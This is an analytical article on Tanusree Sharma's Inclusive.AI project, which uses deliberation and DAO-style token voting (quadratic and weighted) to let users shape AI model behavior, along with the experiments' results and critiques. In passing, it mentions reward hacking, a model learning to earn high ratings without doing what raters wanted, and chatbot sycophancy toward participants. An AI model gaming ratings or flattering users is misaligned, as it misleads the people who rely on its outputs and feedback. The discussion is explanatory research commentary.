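# Tanusree Sharma's case for public participation in AI governance, and its critics

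## Sharma's case for giving the public a direct say in AI behavior

Public participation in AI governance means that people outside the companies that build AI systems help decide how those systems behave. Tanusree Sharma, an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University, argues that ordinary users, especially groups that technology design tends to neglect, should discuss what an AI system produces and then vote on how the developer should change it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues built a web platform, Inclusive.AI, to try this out.

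### From privacy research to a grant from OpenAI

Sharma, who came to the subject from computer security and privacy, took a doctorate in informatics at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Yang Wang and moved to Penn State in August 2024. Sharma's publications include work on the privacy of COVID-19 apps, a cryptocurrency wallet that blind people can operate, and a dataset of images, supplied by blind people, that contain private information. According to the biography that the Max Planck Institute for Informatics published for a talk, Sharma's upbringing in Bangladesh deeply influences this research, much of which concerns power imbalances in technology design. The talk covered both the image dataset and Inclusive.AI, a project intended to give users a part in decisions about AI. On the Penn State lab's page, Sharma presents the newer work as a challenge to "the top-down governance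 model controlled by corporations."

A grant prompted Inclusive.AI. In May 2023 the nonprofit arm of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered ten awards of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by a transparent procedure. The announcement's premise was very close to Sharma's own: "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions." Under its terms, the rules had to stay within the law, and the results would not bind the company for the time being. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, from which a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked the ten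 teams.

OpenAI funded this research into whether companies like OpenAI should decide alone how AI behaves. The award was $110,000, according to Sharma's CV, with Wang as principal investigator and Sharma as co-investigator. It is less clear how closely the company was involved in the work. Penn State's article about the research, *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, mentions "collaborators from OpenAI." But the journal paper it describes, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), lists only university affiliations (Penn State, Illinois, Berkeley and Stanford). The article's phrase may refer to the guidance that OpenAI gave all ten teams during the program.

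### Alignment, specifications and DAOs

Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human values or intentions. A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, but it can then produce false or prejudiced sentences as readily as useful ones, so developers train it further. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model until it produces answers that the second program scores highly. The raters' judgment shapes the model, but the developer hires the raters and writes their instructions. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, observe that this work often goes to people in developing countries because it costs less there. People in the Global South therefore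 already help to make AI systems, but as hired labor.

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. It might settle whether the model gives medical advice, how it handles disputed political claims, or what sort of person it depicts when a user asks for a picture of "a nurse."

The third concept, the decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, comes from cryptocurrency. Members govern a DAO by voting with tokens, under rules that run as software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. Members commit tokens for or against a proposal, and in the purest cases the software carries out the result automatically, for example by releasing money from a shared fund. The idea dates from the mid-2010s. *Inclusive.AI*, a 2023 report to OpenAI by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, recounts how attackers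 drained $50 million from the first prominent example, an investment fund called The DAO.

Before the grant, Sharma and colleagues had analyzed more than 100 of these organizations, according to the University of Illinois project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*. They wanted to apply the organizations' voting methods to AI, but not their investment functions. At the grant program's demo day in September 2023, the team told the audience that it was "not reinventing the wheel" and wanted to find out whether existing blockchain tools had any value for AI (transcript in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI*, 2023).

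### The argument

Sharma's case starts from who currently decides how AI behaves. Efforts to align or govern AI are "largely top-down, controlled by big tech corporations and institutions," Sharma told Penn State. In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues describe the usual process, in which a company writes an internal content policy on what its models may say or depict and then builds that policy into training. They grant that this keeps control in one place, but object that no step gathers the preferences of the people affected and that relying on experts or majority opinion can push minority views aside. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it announced a "Collective Alignment" team in January 2024 to collect public input and encode it into its systems. The company still chose what to ask and what to do with the answers.

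These decisions harm some groups more than others, which is why Sharma puts underserved groups first. Sharma and colleagues distinguish between allocative harms, where a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, and representational harms, where it stereotypes or stigmatizes a group. People with disabilities are at particular risk because they are often among the earliest users of AI tools.

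The 2023 report's main example is Be My AI. Since 2015, the app Be My Eyes has connected blind people with sighted volunteers who tell them what is in front of the phone's camera. In 2023 the company began testing Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 model to describe pictures instead. At first it described people's faces to testers, but then it began to leave them out. On September 18, the company explained in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's engine might blur faces or omit facial descriptions during the test because of "legitimate privacy considerations," and that blind users understandably found this frustrating. That same week, David Redmond described heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some people blamed Be My Eyes for taking away a tool that had changed their lives.

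Sharma and colleagues see this as a clear case of unequal power. Nobody consulted blind people before changing a tool they relied on for routine tasks, and they could respond only with an outcry. The team suggests that a structured vote would have shown what users wanted and how strongly.

The episode supports their main point, though it is messier than their account. In *Announcing 'Be My AI,' Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023), Be My Eyes said it had been working with the blind community on the new feature for seven months. As Sharma's diagnosis would suggest, that consultation seems not to have reached the decision about faces, which lay with the model's supplier. But the people in the photographs also have an interest in privacy, and they would have had no voice in a vote among the app's users. The law was a further constraint. A beta tester, Lane (2023), in *Exciting news!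 Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*, named "the legal issues around describing faces" as the most notable of the test's ups and downs, and OpenAI's program let the public choose rules only within the law. A vote by blind users would have brought out an interest that the decision-makers had underweighted, but it could hardly have settled the conflict with privacy. Four months before the outcry, OpenAI had published a list of questions for grant applicants that included whether models that read images should identify a person's gender, race, emotion or name, but Sharma's team worked on a different question.

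Sharma has used several of the usual methods for asking users what they think, but told Penn State that surveys and similar methods don't let people discuss ideas, learn from one another or reach a shared decision. Sharma and colleagues also object in their papers that researchers ask once, while the technology keeps changing. OpenAI's review lends this some support, since many of the ten teams found that public views shifted often, sometimes from one day to the next. A company could address the second objection by repeating its surveys, and focus groups already let people talk to each other. The proposal differs from ordinary user research because the participants themselves make a decision at the end. Whether discussion improves that decision is an empirical question, and Sharma and colleagues list a comparison with crowd voting without deliberation among their plans for future work.

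The 2026 paper concludes that "aligning model specifications with collective preferences is necessary for socially responsive AI systems." People affected by a model would deliberate in small groups, which political theorists call mini-publics, and then vote on what the developer should change. Sharma expects the discussion to produce compromise and some understanding of other views, and the vote to deal with the disagreement that remains.

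A simple majority vote would again leave underserved groups with little say, because they are usually minorities. At the demo day, the team proposed two corrections. The first is quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same option requires more tokens than the last, limiting the influence of people who hold many tokens. The second changes how tokens are distributed. In the 2023 report, Sharma and colleagues envisage giving underrepresented groups extra voting power depending on the proposal, so blind users might have more weight on a question about image descriptions. "The aim is to balance the tension between majority rule and minority protection," Sharma told Penn State. But someone would have to decide which group should get the extra tokens for each proposal, and that can be difficult. In the Be My AI case, both the blind users and the people in their photographs could have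 claimed them.

The argument calls for a blockchain only at this point, since a citizens' assembly with paper ballots would satisfy every earlier step. The team believes the ledger adds a public record of votes that participants can check without trusting the company, and lets them vote under a pseudonym. According to the 2023 report, the benefits include the removal of "any potential interference or manipulation." A ledger can protect votes once people have cast them, but it can't prevent manipulation of the discussion beforehand, and the same report lists misleading statements, bots and multiple accounts among the platform's weaknesses.

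Sharma's case addresses the part of alignment concerned with whose values a model should follow and what those values require in a particular case. In *Inclusive.AI*, a talk to researchers of online governance, Sharma (2023) called for "the distribution of power through technology in a democratic manner," which is a claim about who should rule on contested questions. Getting a model to follow a specification reliably is a separate problem, and the proposal offers no technique for it. Voting cannot fix some training failures. For instance, a model may learn to earn high ratings without doing what the raters wanted, whether a company's policy staff or a public vote supplied the rules. Sharma's work largely assumes a working training method, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks such failures are the main danger.

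### The three stages of Inclusive.AI

The platform's first test case was a picture that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had produced from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO." The prompt doesn't specify the sex of either person, and image generators tend to draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. OpenAI's list of questions included how models should handle such prompts. According to the University of Illinois page, the team chose this question because the answer would directly and foreseeably affect the groups they had worked with.

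A participant signs in with an email address, and an outside service creates a cryptocurrency wallet for that person in the background. The wallet serves only to prove later that the vote is genuine.

The participant then chats with an AI. They look at the picture and answer yes, no or maybe when asked whether they would want it presented differently. The chatbot then asks what they mean. Sharma and colleagues want this exchange to turn a vague reaction into a stated expectation. Someone who clicks "maybe" might turn out to want several pictures to choose from, a random mix of men and women, or a nurse who matches the profession's actual statistics. The team keeps the conversation as a record of the person's values and adds survey questions on topics such as trust and fairness.

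The authors noticed fewer conflicting opinions in these chatbot conversations, however, than in conversations between people, and they suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. The second stage adds disagreement by moving participants to a discussion forum, where they read how others see the same picture and reply to them. There they "co-validate" their norms, as the team puts it, by trying out their views on others before voting on them. For groups that could not get a conversation going, the researchers had topics ready from a pilot with 56 people in the United States and the Global South. Otherwise the groups had only fixed instructions to guide them, which the authors count as a limitation. They suggest that an AI system might one day act as an impartial facilitator and help people understand each other.

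The last stage is the vote, on a proposal with the title "Update Current AI Model." The researchers drew four options from the chats and discussions:

- use the current model as it is
- use additional information about the user
- track the user's preferences and apply them
- add specific flags or tags to requests

Participants spread voting tokens across the options instead of picking one. A person with 100 tokens might put 20 on each of the first two options and 30 on each of the other two, which records both their preferences and how strong they are. The experiments varied how the tokens were counted and handed out. When a participant presses the button to cast the vote, their wallet signs a message, and Snapshot, a voting service that many DAOs use, registers the vote.

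The same three stages can be used with examples other than the nurse and the CEO. In the study of political video, Sharma and colleagues applied them to a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate and GPT-4's interpretation of it. The opening question became whether the participant found the interpretation useful.

### A button for contesting an answer

In these studies, the researchers chose the output that people discussed. For everyday use, Sharma and colleagues propose letting users choose, through a "Challenge this Response" button inside chatbots and image generators. A user who considers an answer biased, unclear or harmful would press the button to enter a structured space, where they could offer an alternative, debate the issue with other users in real time, and vote on suggestions for improving the model. The developer would receive the contested answers to use in refining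 the model. Over time, the system would combine users' preferences by field, such as politics, health or education.

Chatbots already have a thumbs-down button, but only the company sees that feedback. Other users could see a challenge and dispute it, and the process would end in a tally. A challenge button would also change who takes part. The studies recruited and paid their participants, whereas only people annoyed enough by an answer would press the button, and they may want quite different things from users who saw the same answer and moved on.

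Sharma and colleagues also imagine a model that gives misleading information about vaccine safety, with patients, public health experts and ethicists deliberating over the correction. This example moves away from questions of values, such as how to picture a nurse, where the case for collective preferences is persuasive. Whether a vaccine has a certain side effect is a question of fact, and a vote cannot make a wrong answer right. Including experts helps, but it again raises the question of who should hold the extra tokens, since the patients have the most at stake and the experts know the most.

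## What the Inclusive.AI voting experiments found

Sharma's team tested the platform in two experiments, one on the nurse picture and one on a political debate. Both varied how tokens turned into votes and how many tokens each person received. The platform randomly assigned each participant to one of the four resulting combinations.

### How the votes were counted

In weighted voting, each token that a participant puts on an option counts as one vote. The papers also call this ranked voting, although participants don't rank the options. In quadratic voting, the number of votes a participant gives an option is the square root of the tokens they spend on it, so one vote takes 1 token, two take 4 and three take 9. Either all participants received the same number of tokens, or 20% of them received 80% of the tokens (the 20/80 distribution). Sharma and colleagues meant the large holders to represent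 early adopters of a technology.

Suppose two voters hold 400 tokens each and eight others hold 25 each, for a total of 1,000. Under weighted voting, the two large holders have 800 of the 1,000 votes, or 80% of the power. Under quadratic voting, if everyone backs a single option, each large holder has 20 votes (the square root of 400) and each small holder has 5. Each group then has 40 votes, so the large holders' share falls to 50%. If all ten voters held 100 tokens each, every voter would have a tenth of the power under either method.

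Snapshot, the platform's voting service, adds a step to the usual quadratic formula. According to its user guide, *Voting types*, the software takes the square root of each voter's tokens, adds these up for each option, and squares the totals before working out percentages. In the guide's example, one voter puts 9 tokens on option A, while three others put 4, 1 and 1 on option B. The square roots give A 3 votes and B 4, which would be 57% for B. Squaring those totals gives 9 and 16, so B wins with 64%. The extra step never changes the winner, but it widens the margin. The papers describe only the square root and don't say whether the team used Snapshot's built-in quadratic type.

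### The nurse picture

The journal *Scientific Reports* published the first experiment in March 2026, though the team had already described it in its 2023 report to OpenAI. Round 1 had 102 participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and round 2 had 75 blind participants in the United States. Sharma and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages, and paid each $40 for about an hour. The 2023 report counted 183 participants, while the journal paper counts 177. The paper doesn't explain the difference and repeats the report's demographic percentages unchanged.

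Participants voted on the four options for changing the image model. The table gives the average share of tokens they put on each.

| Group | Keep the model | Use more user information | Track preferences | Add tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Global South, weighted, equal | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
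| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind US users, quadratic, equal | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind US users, quadratic, 20/80 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind US users, weighted, equal | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind US users, weighted, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Tracking preferences came first in all four Global South groups. Among blind users, adding tags came first in three of the four groups, and tracking preferences came first in the other.

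The team tested whether the voting method affected how people divided their tokens, comparing all four shares together. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In round 1, the voting method was linked to how people divided their tokens (p≈0.02), mainly because quadratic voters put about 11 percentage points less on using more user information. In round 2, there was no significant link (p≈0.37). The round 1 result also weakened to p≈0.11 when the team added an interaction term, which allows the effect of the voting method to depend on how the tokens were distributed. The experiment doesn't establish a moderate effect, but with only 18 to 27 people in each group, it could easily have missed one.

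The paper reports that token distribution "significantly affects" the outcome among blind users, but the p-value is 0.08. More importantly, these averages show how participants divided their tokens, counting each person equally regardless of how many tokens they held. An official tally under the 20/80 distribution could look quite different if the few large holders had unusual preferences. The averages also don't add up to 100% in most groups. They total only 84% in the Global South group with quadratic voting and unequal tokens, so some participants apparently left tokens unspent. Part of the drop in support for using more user information may therefore reflect unspent tokens rather than a shift to other options.

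The team also asked participants to rate the vote, partly with questions adapted from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that measures democracy across countries. Participants rated quadratic voting fairer than weighted voting, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale (p=0.037), but lower on participatory democracy (p=0.044) and civil liberties (p=0.022). In the questionnaire that Sharma and colleagues published for their second experiment, the participatory democracy scale covers opportunities to influence the model "beyond just voting." The civil liberties scale covers freedom to express an opinion without fear, which quadratic voting has no obvious reason to reduce.

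Chance is a plausible explanation. The 2023 report lists 13 questions about the voting process and ten democracy scales. With 23 outcomes, about one would be significant on average even if the voting method affected none of them. Neither paper mentions correcting for this. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.002. Neither the advantage in fairness nor the two disadvantages would meet that threshold.

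The results for equal tokens are much stronger. Participants with equal tokens found the process more decisive and worried less that the distribution of power would lead to unexpected outcomes (both p<0.001). They also rated it higher for electoral democracy (p=0.001). All three results would remain significant after the correction. Quadratic voting with equal tokens, the combination that Sharma and colleagues favor, scored well on giving people a meaningful voice, but that result (p=0.003) narrowly misses the stricter threshold. So the experiment gives good evidence that people prefer equal voting power to a system in which a fifth of them hold most of it, and weak evidence that they care how the software converts tokens into votes.

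In the discussions, neither group rejected the image's stereotype outright. Several Global South participants said the image matched what they saw, because nearly all nurses in their countries were women. An American participant made a similar argument, putting the proportion at 86%, but also wanted several images to choose from. People in both groups asked for that choice, and a few valued representation more than statistical accuracy.

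The groups differed more on other points. Some Global South participants thought the nurse stood too close to the CEO, a concern no American raised. These participants were also content with a middle ground between diverse and familiar images, whereas the Americans wanted the AI to be either accurate or open about its inaccuracy. In their discussion, the authors also say that US participants were less tolerant of showing the nurse as a woman, but the quotations in the paper hardly support this. The paper gives no counts for these themes, and because the American participants were all blind, it can't separate the effect of nationality from that of disability.

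### The presidential debate

The second experiment, which the team presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, concerned an AI account of the clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Sharma and colleagues first interviewed ten journalists and media specialists, recruited through personal connections. The experts interpreted the video themselves, then read ChatGPT's version. They found it factually accurate but flat, because it left out the speakers' tone, the personal attacks and the general antagonism of the debate.

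The team then recruited 114 US residents through an online research service and paid each $30. About half were Democrats and 22% were Republicans. The participants' four options were to keep the model, provide more specific facts, add a feedback loop for users, or analyze the speakers' emotions.

"Provide more specific facts" had the highest average share in all four conditions. It received 43% under quadratic voting with equal tokens, 33% under quadratic voting with the 20/80 distribution, and 39% and 40% in the corresponding weighted groups. Analyzing emotions always came second, with 24% to 31%. This second choice was close to what the journalists had asked for, although the authors contrast a public that wanted facts with experts who wanted emotion and narrative. The journalists did not vote, so it is unknown how they would have weighed the two options.

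Sharma and colleagues write in their abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes." Yet the leading option never changed, and the paper reports no test of whether the method altered how people divided their tokens. Its tests of the voting methods are about what participants thought of the process. For example, it reports that quadratic voting (p=0.013) and equal tokens (p=0.038) both reduced concern about unexpected outcomes. But the coefficients are positive, which would mean more concern on the question as printed, unless the team reversed the scale.

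Average ratings of the voting process were similar in all four conditions:

- quadratic voting with equal tokens: 3.89 out of 5
- quadratic voting with the 20/80 distribution: 4.17
- weighted voting with equal tokens: 3.96
- weighted voting with the 20/80 distribution: 3.93

The authors' preferred combination came last, and the same method with unequal tokens came first. The differences are small and the paper reports no test of them, so they don't justify preferring unequal tokens. But on this general measure, the second experiment did not repeat the clearest result of the first.

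Republicans were less likely than Democrats to vote for more facts (p=0.084) and more likely to vote for the feedback loop (p=0.054). Neither difference meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, though the paper's discussion presents both as findings. Republicans also felt more strongly that they could help shape AI through the process, and this difference was clearer (p=0.007). The sample included roughly 25 Republicans, so these differences need to be tested with more people. The paper also warns against reading its comparison of the parties' written comments as a sign of broader political divisions.

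### Whether quadratic voting helps a minority

Both papers claim that quadratic voting let marginalized voices affect design decisions "significantly more than under a traditional one-person-one-vote system." Neither experiment had a one-person-one-vote group. The researchers explain that adding simpler methods, such as choosing a single option, would have required many more participants. In the first experiment, everyone in a round belonged to the same underserved group, so there was no majority for a minority to overcome. The second drew its participants from US residents in general, and its paper reports no separate results for any marginalized group.

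A simple calculation contradicts the claim for ballots like the ones in these experiments. Suppose ten voters have 100 tokens each. Seven put everything on option A and three put everything on option B. The result is 7 to 3 under one person, one vote, 700 to 300 under weighted voting and 70 to 30 under quadratic voting. Snapshot's formula would display it as about 84% to 16%. The three have no more tokens to use, however strongly they feel, and the seven have no reason to hold any back.

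Voters can also split their tokens, but then quadratic voting may treat a determined minority worse than weighted voting does. If six voters each put 60 tokens on A and 40 on B, while the other four each put all 100 on C, C wins under weighted voting with 400 votes, against 360 for A and 240 for B. Under quadratic voting, A wins with about 46 votes, against 40 for C and 38 for B. A would also win under one person, one vote if everyone chose their favorite. The square root discounts concentrated spending, which is likely from a minority with strong views.

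Quadratic voting helps people with few tokens when others have many, as the example with 400 and 25 tokens shows. Such unequal holdings are a problem in DAOs, where members can buy more tokens. But quadratic voting works against the team's other proposal, extra tokens for underserved groups. If the two voters with 400 tokens were blind users whom the designers wanted to favor, quadratic voting would cut their share from 80% to 50%. They would still have more than their 20% under one person, one vote, but only because someone had decided to give them the extra tokens.

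The theory behind quadratic voting assumes that people buy votes with money. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), the price is the square of the number of votes bought. Because each further vote costs more, a person who cares three times as much about the result will buy roughly three times as many votes, provided that an extra vote has the same chance of tipping the result for everyone. The paper proves that this chance is not the same for everyone, but that the method still approaches the outcome with the greatest total benefit as the electorate grows. The argument depends on people giving up something they value to get votes. Tokens that are good for only one ballot have no other use, so someone with a mild preference will spend as many as someone with a strong one.

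A ballot with several questions can make voters give something up without charging them money, because whatever they spend on one question is unavailable for the others. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes a version in which voters receive equal pools of tokens, spend more on the issues they care about, and spend little or nothing on the rest. In *Quadratic Voting*, a guide from RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, people likewise spread "voice credits" over different questions.

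Suppose the seven voters in the first example care more about other questions and spend only 16 tokens each on this one. They cast 4 votes each, or 28 in total. The three who care most spend all 100 tokens, cast 10 votes each, and win by 30 to 28, but they have no say on the other questions. Quadratic voting can express intensity in this sense, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) uses that ability as a criterion for comparing it with one person, one vote. Participants in Sharma's experiments could show how much they preferred one option to another, which some said they valued, but not how much the whole question mattered to them.

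Minorities may also gain when a vote has several winners. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), on votes about public spending, cites research in which spreading votes across seats or projects increased a minority's share of the wins. A city that funds ten projects can include a few that only a minority wants. The paper makes this point about both quadratic voting and cumulative voting, in which people distribute a fixed number of points much as they do in weighted voting, so it is no special reason to choose quadratic voting. Inclusive.AI could put ten decisions about a model on one ballot, but both experiments asked people to vote on a single proposal.

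### Whether people prefer this to a company's decision

On a seven-point scale, participants in the first experiment rated the process 6.23 for being enjoyable or meaningful and 5.80 for how much they would trust it to reflect public consensus on bias. Sharma and colleagues conclude that such a process can increase satisfaction and equity compared with centralized decisions by AI companies.

But no participant experienced a centralized decision. To compare voting with one, the experiment would have needed another group that read the company's decision and its reasons, then answered the same questions. Without that group, the high scores might reflect the voting, the chance to talk, the $40, or the pleasure of being asked. Random assignment allows a fair comparison only among the four kinds of vote the team tested.

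The experiments also did not test Sharma's preference for deliberation over surveys, since neither had a group that only filled in a survey. In the debate experiment, people wrote longer arguments to each other than to the chatbot. In exit interviews after the first experiment, participants said that hearing other views had helped them find compromises or make informed choices, but many also said they had ultimately voted according to their own preferences. The team did not report a vote from before the discussion, so there is no way to tell how many people changed their minds. Both papers list comparisons with top-down moderation and audits by experts as future work.

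## Who sets the agenda, and whether a vote changes the model

The experiments compared ways of voting, on the assumption that the public should have a vote. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes that assumption in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022). The paper appeared a year before Inclusive.AI and concerns participation in general, so applying it to Sharma's proposal extends its argument.

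### Whether AI needs public participation

Himmelreich raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

- no demand for legitimacy calls for it
- it overlaps with governance that already exists
- it takes resources, which leads to injustices
- it is "morally myopic" and creates moral problems of its own
- it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt the call for it

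The objection about legitimacy matters most here, because Sharma's argument starts from who has the authority to decide. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the objection. Public participation takes money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power can justify it, as can pervasive effects on people's lives or their involvement in a common system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds nothing to any of these justifications. For example, a court that uses a coercive AI system was already coercive before it did so.

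Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, since medicine, finance and the courts increasingly depend on it. They add that developers build values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as "fair." Their reply stretches the idea of coercion, because being unable to avoid a technology differs from being forced to pay taxes. It also applies better to a hospital's software than to an image generator, which a user can close. The nurse picture is therefore a weak case for Sharma. Be My AI is a stronger one, because blind people who relied on the app for routine tasks could not easily stop using it, even though nobody had forced them to start. Sharma's argument works best for groups that depend on a tool and have few substitutes, which is narrower than the claim that the public should shape model specifications in general.

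Sharma also has a fairly good answer to the charge of overlap, at least for users in countries such as Bangladesh and Nigeria, who can't vote for the officials who regulate a Californian company. The answer is weaker for blind Americans, who can vote for those officials, although a legislature is unlikely to settle how an image generator depicts a nurse.

The team paid its participants, so the burden did not fall on them. The proposed "Challenge this Response" button could be less fair, because the people whom a system serves worst would have the most answers to contest, and so the most work. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, proposes weighing the cost of participation against the harm a deployment could cause, and spending more where the risk is higher. By that standard, a stereotyped picture would justify a modest effort.

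The remaining two objections are harder to dismiss. A vote among blind users could overlook the people in their photographs, and better image descriptions would not address most of the other disadvantages blind people face. But Sharma's proposal can still be worthwhile even if it corrects only the imbalance of power over the tool. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, also warn against dismissing democratization too soon, though they accept that it may have drawbacks.

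Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, rather than leave decisions to companies. This is compatible with much of Sharma's proposal, since a regulator could run an Inclusive.AI vote and require the company to respond, but less so with a vote that the company runs itself. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, activities convened by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics."

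### Who writes the ballot

Whoever runs a vote also decides what people vote on. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) looked for unstated assumptions about participation in all ten projects that OpenAI funded. They read OpenAI's funding call, the teams' reports and related publications, and they interviewed or emailed people from six teams. Sharma's team was not among them, so Moats and Ganguly's comments on Inclusive.AI are based only on documents.

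They found that most teams tried to produce abstract principles for a single general-purpose model and looked for agreement on them. OpenAI had encouraged some of this. One team said the company preferred statements of what an AI should or should not do.

Moats and Ganguly object that starting from one general model leaves out smaller models built for a particular community. Another of the ten projects, Ubuntu-AI, worked with African artists on an image platform that would trace each output to the artists whose work it drew on, so that they could be credited or paid. Inclusive.AI's proposal, "Update Current AI Model," does start from one general model. Yet the most popular option among Global South participants was to track each user's preferences, which would make that model behave differently for different people, much as separate models would.

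The criticism of abstract principles applies less well to Inclusive.AI. Moats and Ganguly point out that a principle rarely settles what to do in a given situation. They prefer Case Law for AI, which asked people to choose between responses to specific requests, such as one from a tenant whose guest refuses to leave. The researchers could vary the facts, for instance by moving the apartment to another state. Inclusive.AI also began with a specific case, and its ballot offered practical changes, although Moats and Ganguly describe the participants as voting on values.

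But the participants didn't decide whether a picture of a nurse should follow the profession's statistics, show a random mix of people or avoid the stereotype. They could only keep the current model or choose how the system should learn what a user wants. *The urban right to AI* recommends that residents decide on objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work out the technical details within those limits. Sharma's ballot did nearly the reverse, since it had the public choose between tags and tracking and left the objective open.

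Moats and Ganguly place Inclusive.AI among the teams looking for better mathematical ways to sort people's statements. They contrast it with Recursive Public, which used language models to group related opinions and display the disagreements. Taiwanese participants in that project said they treat such results as a starting point for negotiation in person. Sharma's tallies also record disagreement, since they show how people divided their tokens, but the process ends with a winner. The 2026 paper acknowledges that underserved groups may want different things and calls for a "nuanced approach," but gives no procedure for choosing between them.

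Moats and Ganguly credit Inclusive.AI with directly addressing another assumption, that one form of participation suits everyone, because it tested several voting methods with two marginalized groups. Drawing on its results on trust, they suggest that people who distrust AI may need a human moderator instead of a chatbot. In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues report that people with more trust in AI tended to find the voting method more relevant, but the correlation is modest, at about 0.33, and can't show that the chatbot put anyone off. Still, the researchers recruited only people who already used generative AI, and the ballot had no option for people who would rather not have the tool at all.

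Participants had some influence over the agenda, since the options came from their chats and discussions and the suggested topics came from the pilot. But the organizers decided which ideas reached the ballot and how to word them, and the paper doesn't describe how they chose. Surprisingly, no option offered several images to choose from, though participants in both groups had asked for this.

The way the organizers divided the options may also have affected the result. Adding tags came first in three of the four groups of blind participants, with 33%, 34% and 41% of the tokens. But "use additional user information" and "track and apply user preferences" are both forms of personalization, and together they received 49%, 53% and 54% in those groups. If the ballot had offered a single option to personalize images, and participants had spent their tokens the same way, personalization would have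 come first in all three.

Researchers also influence a discussion by choosing its topic, as Moats and Ganguly found in their own small focus group with teachers in Kolkata. They expected complaints about Western examples, and asked ChatGPT to replace a grammar question about a fox with one about the festival of Durga Puja. The teachers were amused, but the fox had not bothered them. They were more worried that ChatGPT would give teachers across the country similar quizzes, which would let students predict the questions. An informal session with a few teachers recruited through personal networks is weak evidence about teachers in general, but it shows how researchers can choose the wrong problem. Sharma's team chose gender stereotypes in generated pictures. Blind participants might have preferred to discuss how AI describes faces, the subject of the Be My AI outcry.

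Sharma and colleagues list the organizers' control over proposals as a limitation of their 2026 paper. In future versions, they would let users, policymakers and regulators write proposals, then test support with informal polls, or "temperature checks," before a formal vote. This would end the organizers' monopoly, but the polls could recreate the problem the platform is meant to solve. A proposal that matters only to blind users may never reach the ballot if it needs broad support to get there. Reserving places on the ballot for proposals from small groups would help.

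### Tokenism and binding force

Tokenism means consulting people without giving them power over the result, and is unrelated to voting tokens. People usually describe it using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation." Maas and Moreno Inglés explain that on the lowest rungs, people have no influence, and those in charge educate or manipulate them into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein classed as tokenism, those in charge may consult people but give their views little weight. The top rungs, "citizen power," range from citizens sharing control of the agenda and the final decision to citizens controlling the whole process.

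Inclusive.AI's experiments belong on the middle rungs, since OpenAI had no obligation to act on the votes. Moats and Ganguly report that Marci Harris of the civic technology organization PopVox argued that a process is not democratic unless it is binding. With nothing at stake, Harris said, it is merely "market research." She was talking about OpenAI's program in general, but her objection is a particular problem for Sharma, because little separates the proposal from ordinary user research if the company can ignore the participants' decision.

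The experiments have a reasonable defense against the charge that their votes were only advisory. They tested four versions of a vote on two populations and did not always get the same winner, so there was no single result for OpenAI to adopt. A pilot can also be useful without binding anyone. The charge would be stronger against a permanent version of the platform that remained advisory.

Many participants nevertheless expected their votes to count. Their average agreement that their contributions would be used appropriately in designing the final model was 6.14 out of 7. One participant was "skeptical that developers will do the right thing," citing commercial needs, lack of time and a tendency to undervalue disabled users' input. The paper doesn't say whether this participant was blind, though the comment suggests so. Critics of co-optation worry about high confidence in an exercise that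 promises nothing, because a company could cite it as public approval.

Members of other teams who spoke to Moats and Ganguly were mostly happy with the program and said OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. But many had the impression that the company was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

Maas and Moreno Inglés want participation to have "teeth," including regulation, outside audits and perhaps different ownership of AI systems. For them, real control includes the power to refuse a system altogether. A modest version of this for Inclusive.AI would require the developer to publish a reply to each vote and let an auditor check any change it promised. The company would still make the final decision, but it would have to explain itself if it ignored a result.

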